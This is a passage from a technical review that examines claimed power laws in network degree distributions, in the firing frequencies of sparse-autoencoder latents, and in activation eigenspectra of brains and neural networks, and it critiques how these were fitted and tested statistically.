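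| Serafino and colleagues | sub-networks of different sizes that follow one curve | 185 networks | 50%, of which 27% strongly |
| Artico and colleagues | a tail like that of Price's model | about 500 testable sequences | 64% |

The collections of networks also differ, so the definitions alone do not explain the gaps between the shares. Every method found power laws in some networks, but none found them in nearly all networks, which the 1999 claim would require.

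Holme attributes the disagreement to two ideas of what a scale-free network is. Some researchers apply the term to a finite network whose degrees fit a power law, while others apply it to a network whose degrees would approach a power law if it kept growing by the same process. Under the second definition, a failed test may mean little, because the same network might pass after growing further. Altmann similarly concludes that persistent controversies over statistical laws in general come mainly from conflicting methods and interpretations, and less from new data.

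The limit definition describes networks that nobody has observed. To test it directly, researchers would have to infer how a network grows and extrapolate that growth, which Holme considers impossible, strictly speaking, when no record of the growth exists. Broido and Clauset looked for indirect evidence in the ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩², which should increase without limit as a network grows if α is between 2 and 3. They found no general upward trend across the 3,662 graphs, and networks with 100 to 1,000 vertices often had larger ratios than much bigger ones. Because these are different networks rather than one network at several stages of growth, the comparison is stronger evidence against a universal law than against the limit definition for any particular network.

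The exact definition is testable but often stricter than applications require. The epidemic threshold in a finite network depends on ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, which can be the same for a lognormal as for a power law. A lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 1.75 has a threshold of about 0.01, the same as a power law with α = 2.5 and a largest degree of 10,000. Broido and Clauset accept that scale-free models can be useful for epidemic thresholds when the degrees are merely heavy-tailed, but they object to results that rely on the behaviour of infinite networks.

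In *me and power laws*, Holme (2018) faults the early work for claiming that rough methods had revealed statistically exact relationships. He writes that if a power law meant only a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, power-law networks would certainly be abundant.

Finding a power law under either definition would still not show how a network formed. Broido and Clauset consider the evidence for preferential attachment strong in scientific citation networks, but they recommend that claims about other networks also use evidence beyond a static degree distribution.

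## How often sparse-autoencoder latents fire

Every latent of a sparse autoencoder has a firing frequency, so a single autoencoder provides thousands of values for the standard tests. Four of the five studies below describe the distribution of these frequencies as a power law or as Zipfian (a power law in rank with an exponent near 1), and the fifth describes it as lognormal. None reports a goodness-of-fit test or a likelihood ratio against another distribution in its main text.

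### The five measurements

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family. Their TopK design keeps the k most active latents for each token and sets the others to zero. They counted firings over 15 million tokens and found that the logarithm of the firing frequency is approximately Gaussian, so the frequency itself is approximately lognormal.

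Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed autoencoders that Gao and colleagues had released and reached a different description. Ayonrinde fitted the frequency of the i-th most active latent with a shifted Zipf curve,

f_i ∝ 1 / (i + β)^s,

where the shift β flattens the curve at the first few ranks. For autoencoders of GPT-2 size, s was about 1.0 and β about 6.8.

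Peter and Søgaard used TopK autoencoders on the second layer of Gemma-2-2b, an open Google language model, and fitted unshifted straight lines. The two most recent studies come from search engineering. Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, counted the images in which each latent of a vision model appears. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, did the same for text passages, using autoencoders trained on models that match queries to documents.

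| Study | Latents | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | several sizes | 15 million tokens | histogram of log frequency | approximately Gaussian |
| Ayonrinde | not stated | 100 million tokens suggested | shifted Zipf curve | s ≈ 1.0, R² = 0.982 |
| Peter and Søgaard | 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 | 100,000 tokens | straight line on log-log rank plot | s = 1.00 to 1.20, R² = 0.868 to 0.887 |
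| Han and colleagues | 18,432, of which 527 to 3,240 active | seven image collections | straight line on log-log rank plot | s = 1.20 to 2.32, R² = 0.917 to 0.973 |
| Clavié and colleagues | 32,768 | MS MARCO text collection | visual comparison with word frequencies | Zipfian, "not a perfect fit" |

As with any sorted data, a high R² is weak evidence here.

### Peter and Søgaard's dictionary power law

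Peter and Søgaard wanted autoencoders that still work when a user keeps only part of the dictionary. The order of the latents has no effect on an autoencoder's output, so they could sort the latents by importance after training and keep the first G. They argued that this should work because importance follows a power law, a claim they called the dictionary power law hypothesis.

They trained the three autoencoders on 50 million tokens, with 64, 128 and 256 active latents per token, so that each had the same ratio of active latents to dictionary size. They then measured three quantities:

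| Quantity | Rank exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the dictionary's covariance matrix | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.916 to 0.922 |
| Mean squared activation of each latent | 1.03 to 1.27 | 0.741 to 0.857 |
| Firing frequency of each latent | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.868 to 0.887 |

The slopes were slightly shallower for the larger autoencoders. Peter and Søgaard described the eigenvalue fits as clear power laws. For the other two quantities, they found an approximate power law only in the middle of the range, with a steeper fall among the least-used latents. They nevertheless called the results strong evidence for their hypothesis.

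Sorting latents by mean squared activation gave better reconstructions than sorting them by firing frequency. The first 16,000 or 32,000 latents of a larger sorted autoencoder performed about as well as an autoencoder trained at that size. Peter and Søgaard also trained Matryoshka autoencoders, which use nested dictionaries. These reconstructed the activations better at every size, but their latents were harder to interpret.

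These results require only that latents differ greatly in importance. If a few thousand latents account for most of the total, keeping them is a good strategy whether importance follows a power law or a lognormal. The method worked less well when the latents kept were a small fraction of the dictionary. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides one latent's role among several. If they are right, firing frequencies depend on the dictionary's size as well as on the model under study.

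### Which end is the tail?

Peter and Søgaard describe a "sharp decline in the tail". "Tail" here means the right-hand end of the rank plot, where the latents fire least, not the upper tail.

The decline is among rarely firing latents, many of which the threshold in the standard procedure would exclude. It is therefore compatible with an exact power law among the frequently firing latents. Misreading it as a decline in the upper tail would suggest that the power law fails where it matters most.

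A straight line fitted to the whole plot includes the rare latents, which a threshold fit would exclude, and its exponent depends heavily on them. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, half of the points lie between ranks 8,192 and 16,384, the last 7% of the logarithmic rank axis.

### How a lognormal bends on a rank plot

A lognormal produces the bend that Peter and Søgaard describe. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the frequency, and consider a latent z standard deviations above the mean, so that ln f = μ + σz. Its rank r is approximately N · Q(z), where N is the number of latents and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. If φ is the normal density, the downward slope of the rank plot at that point is

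s(z) = σ · Q(z) / φ(z).

The slope increases steadily from left to right. The table gives its value in general and for σ = 1.3:

| Share of latents at least this frequent | Rank among 16,384 | Slope | Slope if σ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 22 | 0.30σ | 0.40 |
| 2.3% | 373 | 0.42σ | 0.55 |
| 16% | 2,600 | 0.66σ | 0.85 |
| 50% | 8,192 | 1.25σ | 1.63 |
| 84% | 13,785 | 3.48σ | 4.5 |
| 98% | 16,011 | 18.1σ | 24 |

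The plot curves gently over the first few thousand ranks and then drops almost vertically. A least-squares line through all the points has a slope of 0.90σ, or 1.17 for σ = 1.3, which is within the range Peter and Søgaard report. But the slope among the most frequent 2.3% of latents is only about 0.55. These slopes correspond to density exponents of α = 1.85 for the fitted line and 2.8 for the most frequent latents. If the frequencies are lognormal, the fitted exponent makes the upper tail look much heavier than it is.

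The R² of a straight line fitted to log frequency against log rank is the squared correlation between the two. For a large lognormal sample it is 0.82, whatever the values of μ and σ. An exact power law with thousands of latents would give more than 0.99. Peter and Søgaard's R² values for firing frequency, 0.868 to 0.887, lie between the two but much closer to the lognormal. A lognormal missing its lowest 5% to 9% of values would match them. Peter and Søgaard's R² values for mean squared activation range from 0.741 to 0.857, on both sides of 0.82.

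This match does not establish a lognormal, because other distributions give similar values. Gao and colleagues also examined mean squared activation and found that its logarithm looks more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls exponentially on both sides. If the density of ln x falls as e^(−y/b) at a distance y above its peak, then x has a power-law upper tail with α = 1 + 1/b. A straight line through the full rank plot of such data has an R² of 0.81. Data with and without a true power-law upper tail thus give almost the same R².

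### Two descriptions of similar autoencoders

Gao and colleagues used a histogram and Ayonrinde used a rank plot, which partly explains why their descriptions differ. Under a rank law with s = 1, the latent at rank N/2 fires only twice as often as the one at rank N. Half of all latents would then have frequencies within a factor of two of the minimum, so a histogram of log frequency would be highest at its left edge. A Gaussian histogram instead has many latents to the left of its peak.

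Ayonrinde's curve fits the data very closely between ranks 100 and 20,000, with an R² of 0.996, but beyond rank 20,000 the latents fire considerably less often than it predicts. Ayonrinde does not state the size of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues used 32,768 latents in many of their GPT-2 experiments, and in a dictionary of that size the poorly fitted ranks would contain 39% of the latents. These latents would be prominent in a histogram but easy to overlook on a rank plot, where they would fill only the last 5% of a logarithmic rank axis.

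The middle ranks of Ayonrinde's curve are better evidence about its distribution. If 32,768 latents followed a lognormal, a straight line fitted through ranks 100 to 20,000 on logarithmic axes would have an R² of about 0.96, clearly below the 0.996 for Ayonrinde's curve. With 131,072 latents, another size that Gao and colleagues used, the R² would be about 0.99, and the difference would mean little. The drop in Ayonrinde's plot begins near rank 24,000, which suggests the dictionary had 32,768 latents. Over much of the dictionary, the frequencies may therefore follow a power law more closely than a single lognormal would, with a separate shortfall among the rarest latents.

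Part of this shape exists before training. Ayonrinde found that latent firing frequencies in an untrained autoencoder followed a Zipf curve up to about rank 3,000. After training, they did so up to about rank 24,000. A Zipf curve over the first few thousand ranks is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has learned the concepts a language model uses.

Ayonrinde speculates that latents are Zipf-distributed for the same reason that words are, since both act as units of meaning. Ayonrinde also speculates that the cause could be a kind of preferential attachment, in which latents that fire often early in training receive more updates, become more useful and fire more often still. Other processes, such as random typing, can also produce Zipf-distributed word frequencies, so the shape of the distribution alone does little to identify its cause.

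### The upper limit on frequency

A latent can't fire on more than 100% of tokens, and this limit rules out some power-law fits. In a TopK autoencoder, k latents fire on each token, so the firing frequencies add up to k. If 32,768 latents follow an unshifted rank law with s = 1 and 32 of them fire per token, the frequencies are A, A/2, A/3 and so on, and they add up to about 10.97A. A must then be about 2.9, so the most active latent would have to fire on about 290% of tokens.

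For the largest autoencoder that Peter and Søgaard trained, with 65,536 latents and 256 active, the same calculation gives firing rates above 100% for the first 21 latents, so an unshifted rank law with these exponents cannot hold over the whole dictionary, whatever the data.

Ayonrinde's shift solves this problem. With β = 6.8, 32,768 latents and 32 active per token, the most active latent would fire on 49% of tokens. Solving the shifted formula for the rank gives

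i = (A / f)^(1/s) − β,

and the number of latents per unit of frequency is the derivative of this expression, in which β disappears. The shifted Zipf curve is therefore an exact power-law density with α = 1 + 1/s and an upper limit. The shift only determines where the limit lies.

The predicted maximum of 49% is close to what Gao and colleagues found in several GPT-2 small autoencoders, where the most active latent fired on about 40% of tokens. A lognormal with σ = 1.3 and the same average frequency would give a maximum of about 8%. To reach 40%, σ would have to be about 2.

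However, these few latents may not belong to the same population as the rest. The densest fired more often towards the end of the text, the second densest fired more often towards the beginning, and the third responded to the first token. A fourth, which fired on about 20% of tokens, responded to repetitive sequences. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, and first tokens would make up a smaller share of longer passages. The largest values in the sample, which matter most for a claim about the upper tail, therefore partly reflect passage length.

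### Counting images and passages

Han et al. and Clavié et al. measured how many images or passages each latent fires on, because search engines use this number to weight terms. The ranking formula BM25 gives rare terms a high weight and terms found in nearly every document a weight close to zero. Both teams treated latents like words and argued that BM25 suits latents because their frequencies are Zipfian.

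Han and colleagues divided each image into 729 patches and let 16 latents fire per patch. They added up each latent's activations over the patches and kept only the 16 latents with the largest totals, so the latents' frequencies, measured as shares of images, add up to 16. An exact power law in rank would require the top latent to appear in about 350% of the images with the shallowest reported exponent (1.20) and the largest number of active latents (3,240). Any other combination in the reported ranges gives a larger figure. The real curves must therefore be much flatter at the top than the fitted lines and steeper further down.

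Han and colleagues conclude from their exponents that visual latents are more heavy-tailed than words, whose rank exponent is about 1. The comparison is unreliable because the filter keeps only the 16 strongest latents in each image, out of an average of about 3,133 active ones. The filter therefore makes weak latents look rarer than they are and steepens the rank plot.

Clavié and colleagues found the opposite. They kept every latent that fired anywhere in a passage, and their curve was shallower than the one for words, with a group of latents at the top that appear in almost every passage. Counting by passage can produce this saturation on its own. If a latent fires on a share f of tokens, independently from token to token, it appears in a passage of L tokens with probability 1 − (1 − f)^L. With L = 100, a latent that fires on 5% of tokens appears in 99.4% of passages, and one that fires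 on 40% appears in practically all of them. The eightfold difference in token frequency almost disappears, while rare latents keep nearly the same proportions to each other. If token counts followed an exact power law, passage counts would therefore deviate from it, and exponents from the two kinds of count are not comparable.

The search results don't depend on an exact power law either. Han and colleagues report that a simple scoring method without frequency weights performed about as well as BM25 after they applied the 16-latent filter. Clavié and colleagues found that frequency weighting was important for their unfiltered latents. Both findings are consistent with some latents firing much more often than others, which would also be true under a lognormal distribution.

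### What a proper test must handle

Latents that never fire in the sample can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, which has no zero. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their experiments, but only 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents. An analyst should report how many latents are missing from the plot and why. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the number Peter and Søgaard used for testing, a latent with a true frequency of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never firing, so a missing latent may be rare rather than dead.

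Counting noise distorts the frequencies just above this floor. The average latent in Peter and Søgaard's autoencoders fired about 391 times in the test, enough for a precise estimate, but the count for a latent expected to fire ten times will typically be off by about 30%. Keeping only latents with at least 100 firings would limit the noise to about 10%, provided that firings are independent. That threshold is 0.1% of tokens in a sample of 100,000 and 0.0007% in the 15 million tokens that Gao and colleagues used.

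Firings are not independent. For example, a latent for a legal term may fire many times in one contract and nowhere else. If Peter and Søgaard's test tokens came in full windows of 512, there were only about 195 windows, and the estimated frequencies of latents tied to particular subjects could be far less precise than if firings were independent. An analyst can measure this uncertainty by resampling whole documents instead of tokens, much as Baquero and Menezes sampled whole Bitcoin transactions.

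The latents also depend on each other. TopK keeps only k latents active per token, so one latent firing can keep another from firing, and feature splitting can turn one common latent into several rarer ones. A test that treats each latent as an independent draw may therefore be too strict or too lenient. Training several autoencoders from different random starting points would show how much the exponent varies. Clavié and colleagues trained five per model, but used them to average search performance.

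Training methods directly affect the low end of the firing-rate distribution. Gao and colleagues use an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active latents missed. This loss pushes latents that have nearly stopped firing to fire again, so Gao and colleagues regard one firing per 10 million tokens as a rough minimum. A lower limit in the data may therefore result from a training setting.

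Ayonrinde builds the Zipf curve into training. One version gives extra training to latents that are in the least active quarter and fire less than 60% as often as the curve predicts. Another assigns each latent a quota of firings taken from the curve. Ayonrinde found that these quotas recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal quotas, which is good evidence that useful latents have unequal frequencies. This result does not favour a power law over a lognormal, because no run used lognormal quotas. Researchers also cannot test for Zipf's law using the frequencies of an autoencoder trained with Zipf quotas.

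With so many latents, a test can reject almost any simple formula, so a p-value of zero would not be very informative. The coefficient of variation c, which Malevergne and colleagues used for city sizes, is more useful because it is close to 1 for a power law and lower for a lognormal. But the upper limit on frequency also lowers c, as the table shows for a dictionary of 32,768 latents. The power-law column assumes Ayonrinde's curve with s = 1 and β = 6.8.

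| Share of latents above the threshold | Latents kept | c, power law with upper limit | c, lognormal | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 745 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 16% | 5,199 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 16,384 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.008 |

The lognormal column is the same for any σ, because changing σ multiplies the standard deviation and the mean by the same factor. If only the top 2.3% of latents are above the threshold, the two distributions are practically indistinguishable, and an analyst who ignores the upper limit could mistake a power law for a lognormal. With the top 16% or half of the latents, the difference is many times the random error. Dependence between latents would increase that error, but probably not enough to hide the difference. Firing counts from a single released autoencoder could therefore largely settle whether Ayonrinde's curve or a lognormal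 describes them better.

### Zipfian frequencies in synthetic benchmarks

The frequencies of the artificial features in *SynthSAEBench* follow a rank law by default, and lognormal frequencies would make it a different test. Under Ayonrinde's curve with 32,768 features, the most common 1% account for about 45% of firings. Under a lognormal with σ = 1.3, they account for about 15%, and features of middling frequency make up a much larger share.

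An autoencoder that captures the common features well could score better on Zipfian data than on lognormal data with the same number of features. Adding a lognormal option to the benchmark would let researchers check whether their ranking of autoencoder designs depends on the Zipfian assumption.

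## Power-law eigenspectra of activations and dictionaries

Firing frequencies are separate measurements, one for each latent. The eigenvalues of activations, which measure variance along perpendicular directions, all come from one covariance matrix. Many researchers report that the n-th largest eigenvalue falls as a power of its rank,

λ_n = c · n^(−s).

This is a rank claim with rank exponent s, which papers on eigenspectra usually call α.

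### The claim from mouse visual cortex

Interest in these exponents grew out of a neuroscience experiment. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, the first area of the cortex to process images. According to the summary in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020), the eigenvalues for 2,800 natural images followed a power law from about the tenth onwards, with s close to 1.

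A neuron's response to an image varies from one showing to the next. This noise adds variance in every direction, so ordinary eigenvalues mix the variance due to the images with variance that has nothing to do with them. Stringer and colleagues therefore showed every image at least twice and used cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA):

1. Find the perpendicular directions of greatest variance in the responses to the first showing.
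2. Project the responses to both showings onto each direction.
3. For each direction, multiply the two projections image by image and average the products.

Barrios Morales (2024), in *The Dynamics of Neural Codes in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, derives why this works. Each response consists of a signal that repeats across showings and noise that does not. The noise in the second showing is independent of everything in the first, so the product of the two averages to zero. This leaves the variance of the signal, plus a term that combines the signal with the noise of the first showing. The extra term vanishes only if the directions found in the noisy data approach the true directions of the signal.

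Errors in the estimated eigenvectors (the directions whose variances are the eigenvalues) also distort the spectrum. The true eigenvectors concentrate variance in the early ranks more strongly than any other set of perpendicular directions. Noisy estimates therefore move some of the signal's variance to later ranks, which makes the estimated spectrum fall too slowly.

### The smoothness bound

The exponent 1 matters because of a theorem about smooth responses. Suppose that the images vary in d independent ways, and picture the response as a sum of waves over the space of images. In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequency up to f grows as f^d, so the n-th wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d). Differentiating a wave multiplies its variance by the square of its frequency, n^(2/d). The total variance of the derivative is then proportional to the sum of n^(−s) · n^(2/d), which is finite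 only if

s > 1 + 2/d.

This argument is simplified. Stringer and colleagues proved the bound for the limit of infinitely many neurons. Natural images vary in so many ways that 2/d is close to zero, so the bound is close to 1. With a smaller exponent, tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in the response. They conjectured that an exponent near 1 makes the responses about as varied as they can be while remaining smooth.

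The theorem has little bearing on a finite network. With 10,000 eigenvalues, the total variance is about 15.7 times the largest eigenvalue if s = 0.9, 9.8 times if s = 1 and 6.6 times if s = 1.1, so the ratio changes gradually through s = 1. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* that in finite dimensions the sum of the eigenvalues is bounded for any exponent of zero or more, so the exponent need not reveal the geometry of the representation.

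### Later measurements in brains

Pospisil and Pillow re-analyzed the mouse recordings in 2024 and concluded that a broken power law, with a steeper exponent for later ranks than for early ones, describes the responses better than a single power law. Later eigenvalues fell faster than the original analysis had suggested, which is consistent with the distortion that noisy directions introduce.

The number of images also limits what the recordings can show. According to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, the number of dimensions in the mouse responses grew with the number of images, from about 30 for 32 images to about 1,000 for 2,800. A covariance matrix from T samples has at most T − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, so with 2,800 images a power law that begins at rank 10 can span at most 2.4 powers of ten.

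*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports a cvPCA exponent near 1 in macaque monkeys. Its recordings cover only 166 neurons, too few to be sure that the exponent wouldn't change with more.

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, used functional MRI, which measures brain activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each participant saw about 10,000 photographs several times. Their method finds directions that two sets of responses share on some of the images, then measures their shared variance along those directions on the remaining images. If the responses were unrelated to the images, this estimate would average zero, whereas ordinary eigenvalues are positive even for pure noise.

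Gauthaman and colleagues found a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude of rank, with s = 1.6. The measured variances were about ten times larger than the upper limits they obtained by shuffling the images, which is strong evidence that even the high ranks contain visual information. The slope is harder to interpret, because a non-visual frontal region had a similar slope at about a tenth of the amplitude. They suggest that scale-free structure extends beyond visual cortex, but the measurement itself could produce part of the slope.

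*Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) applies cvPCA to the same collection of brain scans, one cortical area at a time. It counts an area as following a power law if R² is above 0.6. Most areas passed, and their exponents were close to 1. The exceptions included the presubiculum and parts of the temporal lobe.

The two analyses therefore give exponents of about 1 and 1.6 for the same collection. They cover different sets of voxels, which may explain part of the gap. But Gauthaman and colleagues show that the exponent depends on the estimator, so they warn against comparing their value with the one for mice.

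An R² of 0.6 is a very low standard. A spectrum that falls exponentially with rank n, as e^(−n/τ), does not follow a power law, but a straight line fitted through all its ranks on logarithmic axes has an R² of about 0.75 for any τ. An area with an exponential spectrum could therefore count as scale-free. A low R² is also hard to interpret, because noisy eigenvalue estimates in an area with weak visual responses would lower it even if the true spectrum followed a power law.

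### Which ranks researchers fit in artificial networks

An artificial network normally gives the same activations for the same input, so ordinary eigenvalues are free of trial-to-trial noise. Researchers still have to choose which ranks to fit, and their choices differ widely.

Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained eight-layer networks with 200 units per layer to classify handwritten digits. They fitted only the first ten eigenvalues because the spectrum dropped sharply near the tenth and the first ten accounted for more than 95% of the variance. No single power law fits the whole spectrum because of this drop, which may come from the task, since each layer learned to separate ten digits. The fitted exponent was below 1 in the first layer and rose with depth.

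Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, fitted power laws to ranks 10 to 50 of the spectra, starting where Jiang and colleagues stopped. They studied an image autoencoder and the language model GPT-2 XL, using Huber regression, which fits a line while limiting the influence of outliers. In the autoencoder's later layers, they report large deviations from a power law and describe their fits as approximations. When they increased dropout, which switches off random units during training, the spectra of intermediate and late layers became more step-like.

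In GPT-2 XL, the exponent stayed at or below 1 in every layer. Marshall and Kirchner infer from this that random projections of the activations have unbounded variance. That inference holds only if the slope measured over 41 ranks continues indefinitely, but GPT-2 XL has a fixed number of dimensions, so the variance is finite.

Ghosh and colleagues measured image networks trained by other researchers and do not state a fitting range. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, chose the range in which the spectrum looked straight, which favours a good fit. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) uses a fixed range for networks that predict mouse visual cortex activity, and finds steeper exponents in their hidden layers than in the mouse. However, the networks responded to videos while the mice in the original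 experiment saw still images, and the mouse exponent came from cvPCA instead of ordinary eigenvalues.

| Work | Networks | Ranks in the fit | Exponent s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | digit classifiers | 1 to 10 | below 1 in the first layer, higher in deeper layers |
| Ghosh and colleagues | pretrained image networks | not stated | mostly below 1 in convolutional networks, mostly above 1 in vision transformers, near 1 in the deepest layers |
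| Gerum and colleagues | small image classifiers | the straight-looking part | set by the researchers during training |
| Marshall and Kirchner | GPT-2 XL | 10 to 50 | at most 1 in every layer |
| *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* | models of mouse visual cortex | a fixed range | steeper than in the mouse |

The range of ranks can determine the result of a fit. For example, the smooth spectrum λ_n = c · (n + 10)^(−1.5) is a shifted power law, like the curve Ayonrinde fitted to firing frequencies. In the next table, the second column gives the exponent of a line between the two ends of each range of this spectrum, and the third gives the R² of a straight line fitted to an exponential spectrum over the same ranks.

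| Ranks | Exponent for the shifted power law | R² for an exponential spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 10 to 50 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1.44 | 0.93 |

The same spectrum can give an exponent well below 1, almost exactly 1, or well above 1, depending on which ranks researchers fit. Exponents from two networks are therefore comparable only if researchers fit the same ranks in both, and even then they describe only those ranks. An R² above 0.9 over a short range of ranks is not evidence against an exponential spectrum.

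### Whether an exponent of 1 makes a network better

Nassar and colleagues tested the idea that an exponent near 1 is useful by imposing it on networks trained on handwritten digits. During training, they added a penalty that pushed the eigenvalues from the tenth rank onwards towards a power law with s = 1. They then applied adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to cause a wrong answer. The network with the penalty was much more robust than one trained without it.

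The theorem concerns only the final representation, so they also tested whether earlier layers matter. They whitened the middle layer of a three-layer network, which makes all its eigenvalues equal, and imposed s = 1 on the last layer. The penalty on the last layer did not restore the lost robustness in a fully connected network, but it helped in a convolutional one. The exponent of a single layer therefore does not reliably predict the robustness of the whole network.

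Gerum and colleagues varied the target exponent. In fully connected networks, exponents of about 2 to 3 gave better accuracy and robustness than 1, although accuracy varied little (0.93 to 0.95 in the smallest network). In convolutional networks that classified small photographs, low exponents gave the best accuracy and exponents near 3 gave the best robustness. Nassar and colleagues had compared an exponent of 1 only with networks that had no penalty, so their result does not show that 1 is the best value.

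Ghosh and colleagues measured the exponent, without constraining it, in intermediate layers of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tested how well a simple classifier on each layer recognised objects in a different data set. The correlation between accuracy and exponent was −0.92 among layers with exponents above 1 and 0.49 among those with exponents below 1, so accuracy tended to be higher when the exponent was closer to 1. But deeper layers had exponents nearer 1 and also performed better, so depth could explain much of the correlation.

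They also continued training one network on data in which 15% of the labels were wrong, and the exponent moved towards 1 as accuracy improved. To reconcile the results, Gerum and colleagues suggest that networks that learn a task well may end up with an exponent near 1, even though forcing the exponent to 1 does not improve them.

### How finite samples distort eigenvalues

Sampling error tends to make the largest estimated eigenvalues too large and the smallest too small. Suppose 1,000 units have independent, normally distributed activations with a variance of 1, so every true eigenvalue is 1. With 1,000 samples, the 10th largest estimated eigenvalue is about 3.7, the 500th about 0.65 and the 900th about 0.025, so the plot declines steeply although the true spectrum is flat.

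If the true spectrum is a power law with s = 1, N is the number of units and T the number of samples, a standard approximation for normally distributed data gives the relative error at rank n as

(n / T) · ln((N − n) / n).

The approximation holds when the error is small. The error is positive in the first half of the ranks and negative in the second. With 1,000 units and 20,000 samples, it is about +1% at rank 100, zero at rank 500 and −10% at rank 900. A line drawn from rank 500 to rank 900 then gives an exponent of 1.18 instead of 1.

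For the mouse experiment, with 10,000 neurons and 2,800 images, the formula gives an upward bias in the eigenvalues of 2.5% at rank 10 and 16% at rank 100. A true exponent of 1 would look like about 0.95 between those ranks. Repeated showings do not remove this bias, because they use the same images. The bias is small, but it matters for a claim that the exponent lies just above 1.

Barrios Morales measured the effect of sample size on recordings from mouse brains. The exponent settled only with more than about 20 time samples per neuron, and was typically higher with fewer. This agrees with the formula, since a small sample depresses the last eigenvalues most. The exponent also rose when Barrios Morales counted spikes in time windows longer than about 100 milliseconds, but was stable for shorter ones.

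Large samples are easy to obtain from artificial networks. GPT-2 XL represents each token with 1,600 numbers, so a million tokens provide 625 samples per dimension. But tokens from the same document resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller.

### Likelihood ratios on eigenvalues

Barrios Morales also applied Clauset and colleagues' comparison of distributions to eigenvalues. The recordings came from 16 regions of the mouse brain during spontaneous activity, when the animals were not performing a task. Barrios Morales grouped strongly correlated neurons into clusters of up to 128 and calculated the eigenvalues within clusters. The power law fitted significantly better than an exponential in 14 of the 16 regions, but the comparison with a lognormal was inconclusive in all 16.

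These ties are weak support for a power law. A cluster of 128 neurons has only 128 eigenvalues, too few to detect a slight bend, and a lognormal can closely resemble a power law. The thesis connects such spectra to a theory that the brain operates close to instability. The theory predicts a power law in the upper tail of the eigenvalues, but the ties don't show whether a power law fits better than a lognormal.

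Another problem with the p-values is that the likelihood ratio test assumes independent draws, but eigenvalues are not independent. The eigenvalues of a random covariance matrix repel one another, meaning that two of them are much less likely to be very close together than two independent values, so they are more evenly spaced than an independent sample.

The bootstrap goodness-of-fit test compares the data with synthetic sets of independent values, which scatter more widely around their fitted curves than eigenvalues do. The distances between the synthetic sets and their fits are therefore too large, so the test rejects the power law too rarely. Artico and colleagues found a similar effect for the degrees in networks that grow by preferential attachment. Sampling bias has the opposite effect, because it bends the measured spectrum away from a power law even when the true spectrum follows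 one. The two errors may not cancel, so a p-value from the standard procedure is hard to interpret, whether it is high or low.

The usual standard error of the exponent is also wrong, because it treats each eigenvalue as a new observation and so shrinks as the number of eigenvalues grows. The true covariance matrix has fixed eigenvalues, and the uncertainty comes from estimating them with a limited number of tokens or images. For T normally distributed samples, the estimate of a well-separated eigenvalue has a relative standard error of about √(2/T), however many other eigenvalues there are. With 20,000 samples, this is about 1%.

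### Eigenvalues of sparse-autoencoder dictionaries

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li and colleagues also fitted power laws to the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders, using the 100 largest eigenvalues. The slopes were steepest in the middle layers of the language model.

Token sampling does not directly affect these eigenvalues, because the trained dictionary lists every direction exactly. However, an exponent from a dictionary is not directly comparable with one from activations. Each latent counts once in the dictionary's spectrum, whether it fires on half of all tokens or on one in a million, while directions that are active often and strongly contribute more to the covariance of activations. The dictionary's spectrum can also change when the model's activations have not, for example if a larger autoencoder splits one latent into several with similar directions.

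The range is again short. Gemma-2-2b, the model that Peter and Søgaard used, has 2,304-dimensional activations, so even a dictionary with 65,536 latents has at most 2,304 non-zero eigenvalues. The 100 largest eigenvalues cover only 4% of those ranks.

If 16,384 directions pointed at random in 2,304 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue would be about 4.8 times the smallest. A power law with an exponent of 0.54, the smallest that Peter and Søgaard found for a dictionary, implies a ratio of about 65. The dictionary directions are therefore spread much less uniformly than random ones, whatever the exact shape of the spectrum.

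The evidence for a power law is much weaker. Peter and Søgaard's fits had an R² of 0.916 to 0.922. There is no sampling error here, so an exact power law would give 1. The remaining 8% of the variation must come from a departure from the straight line, either a smooth curve or a break at one end.

### What an adequate test would use

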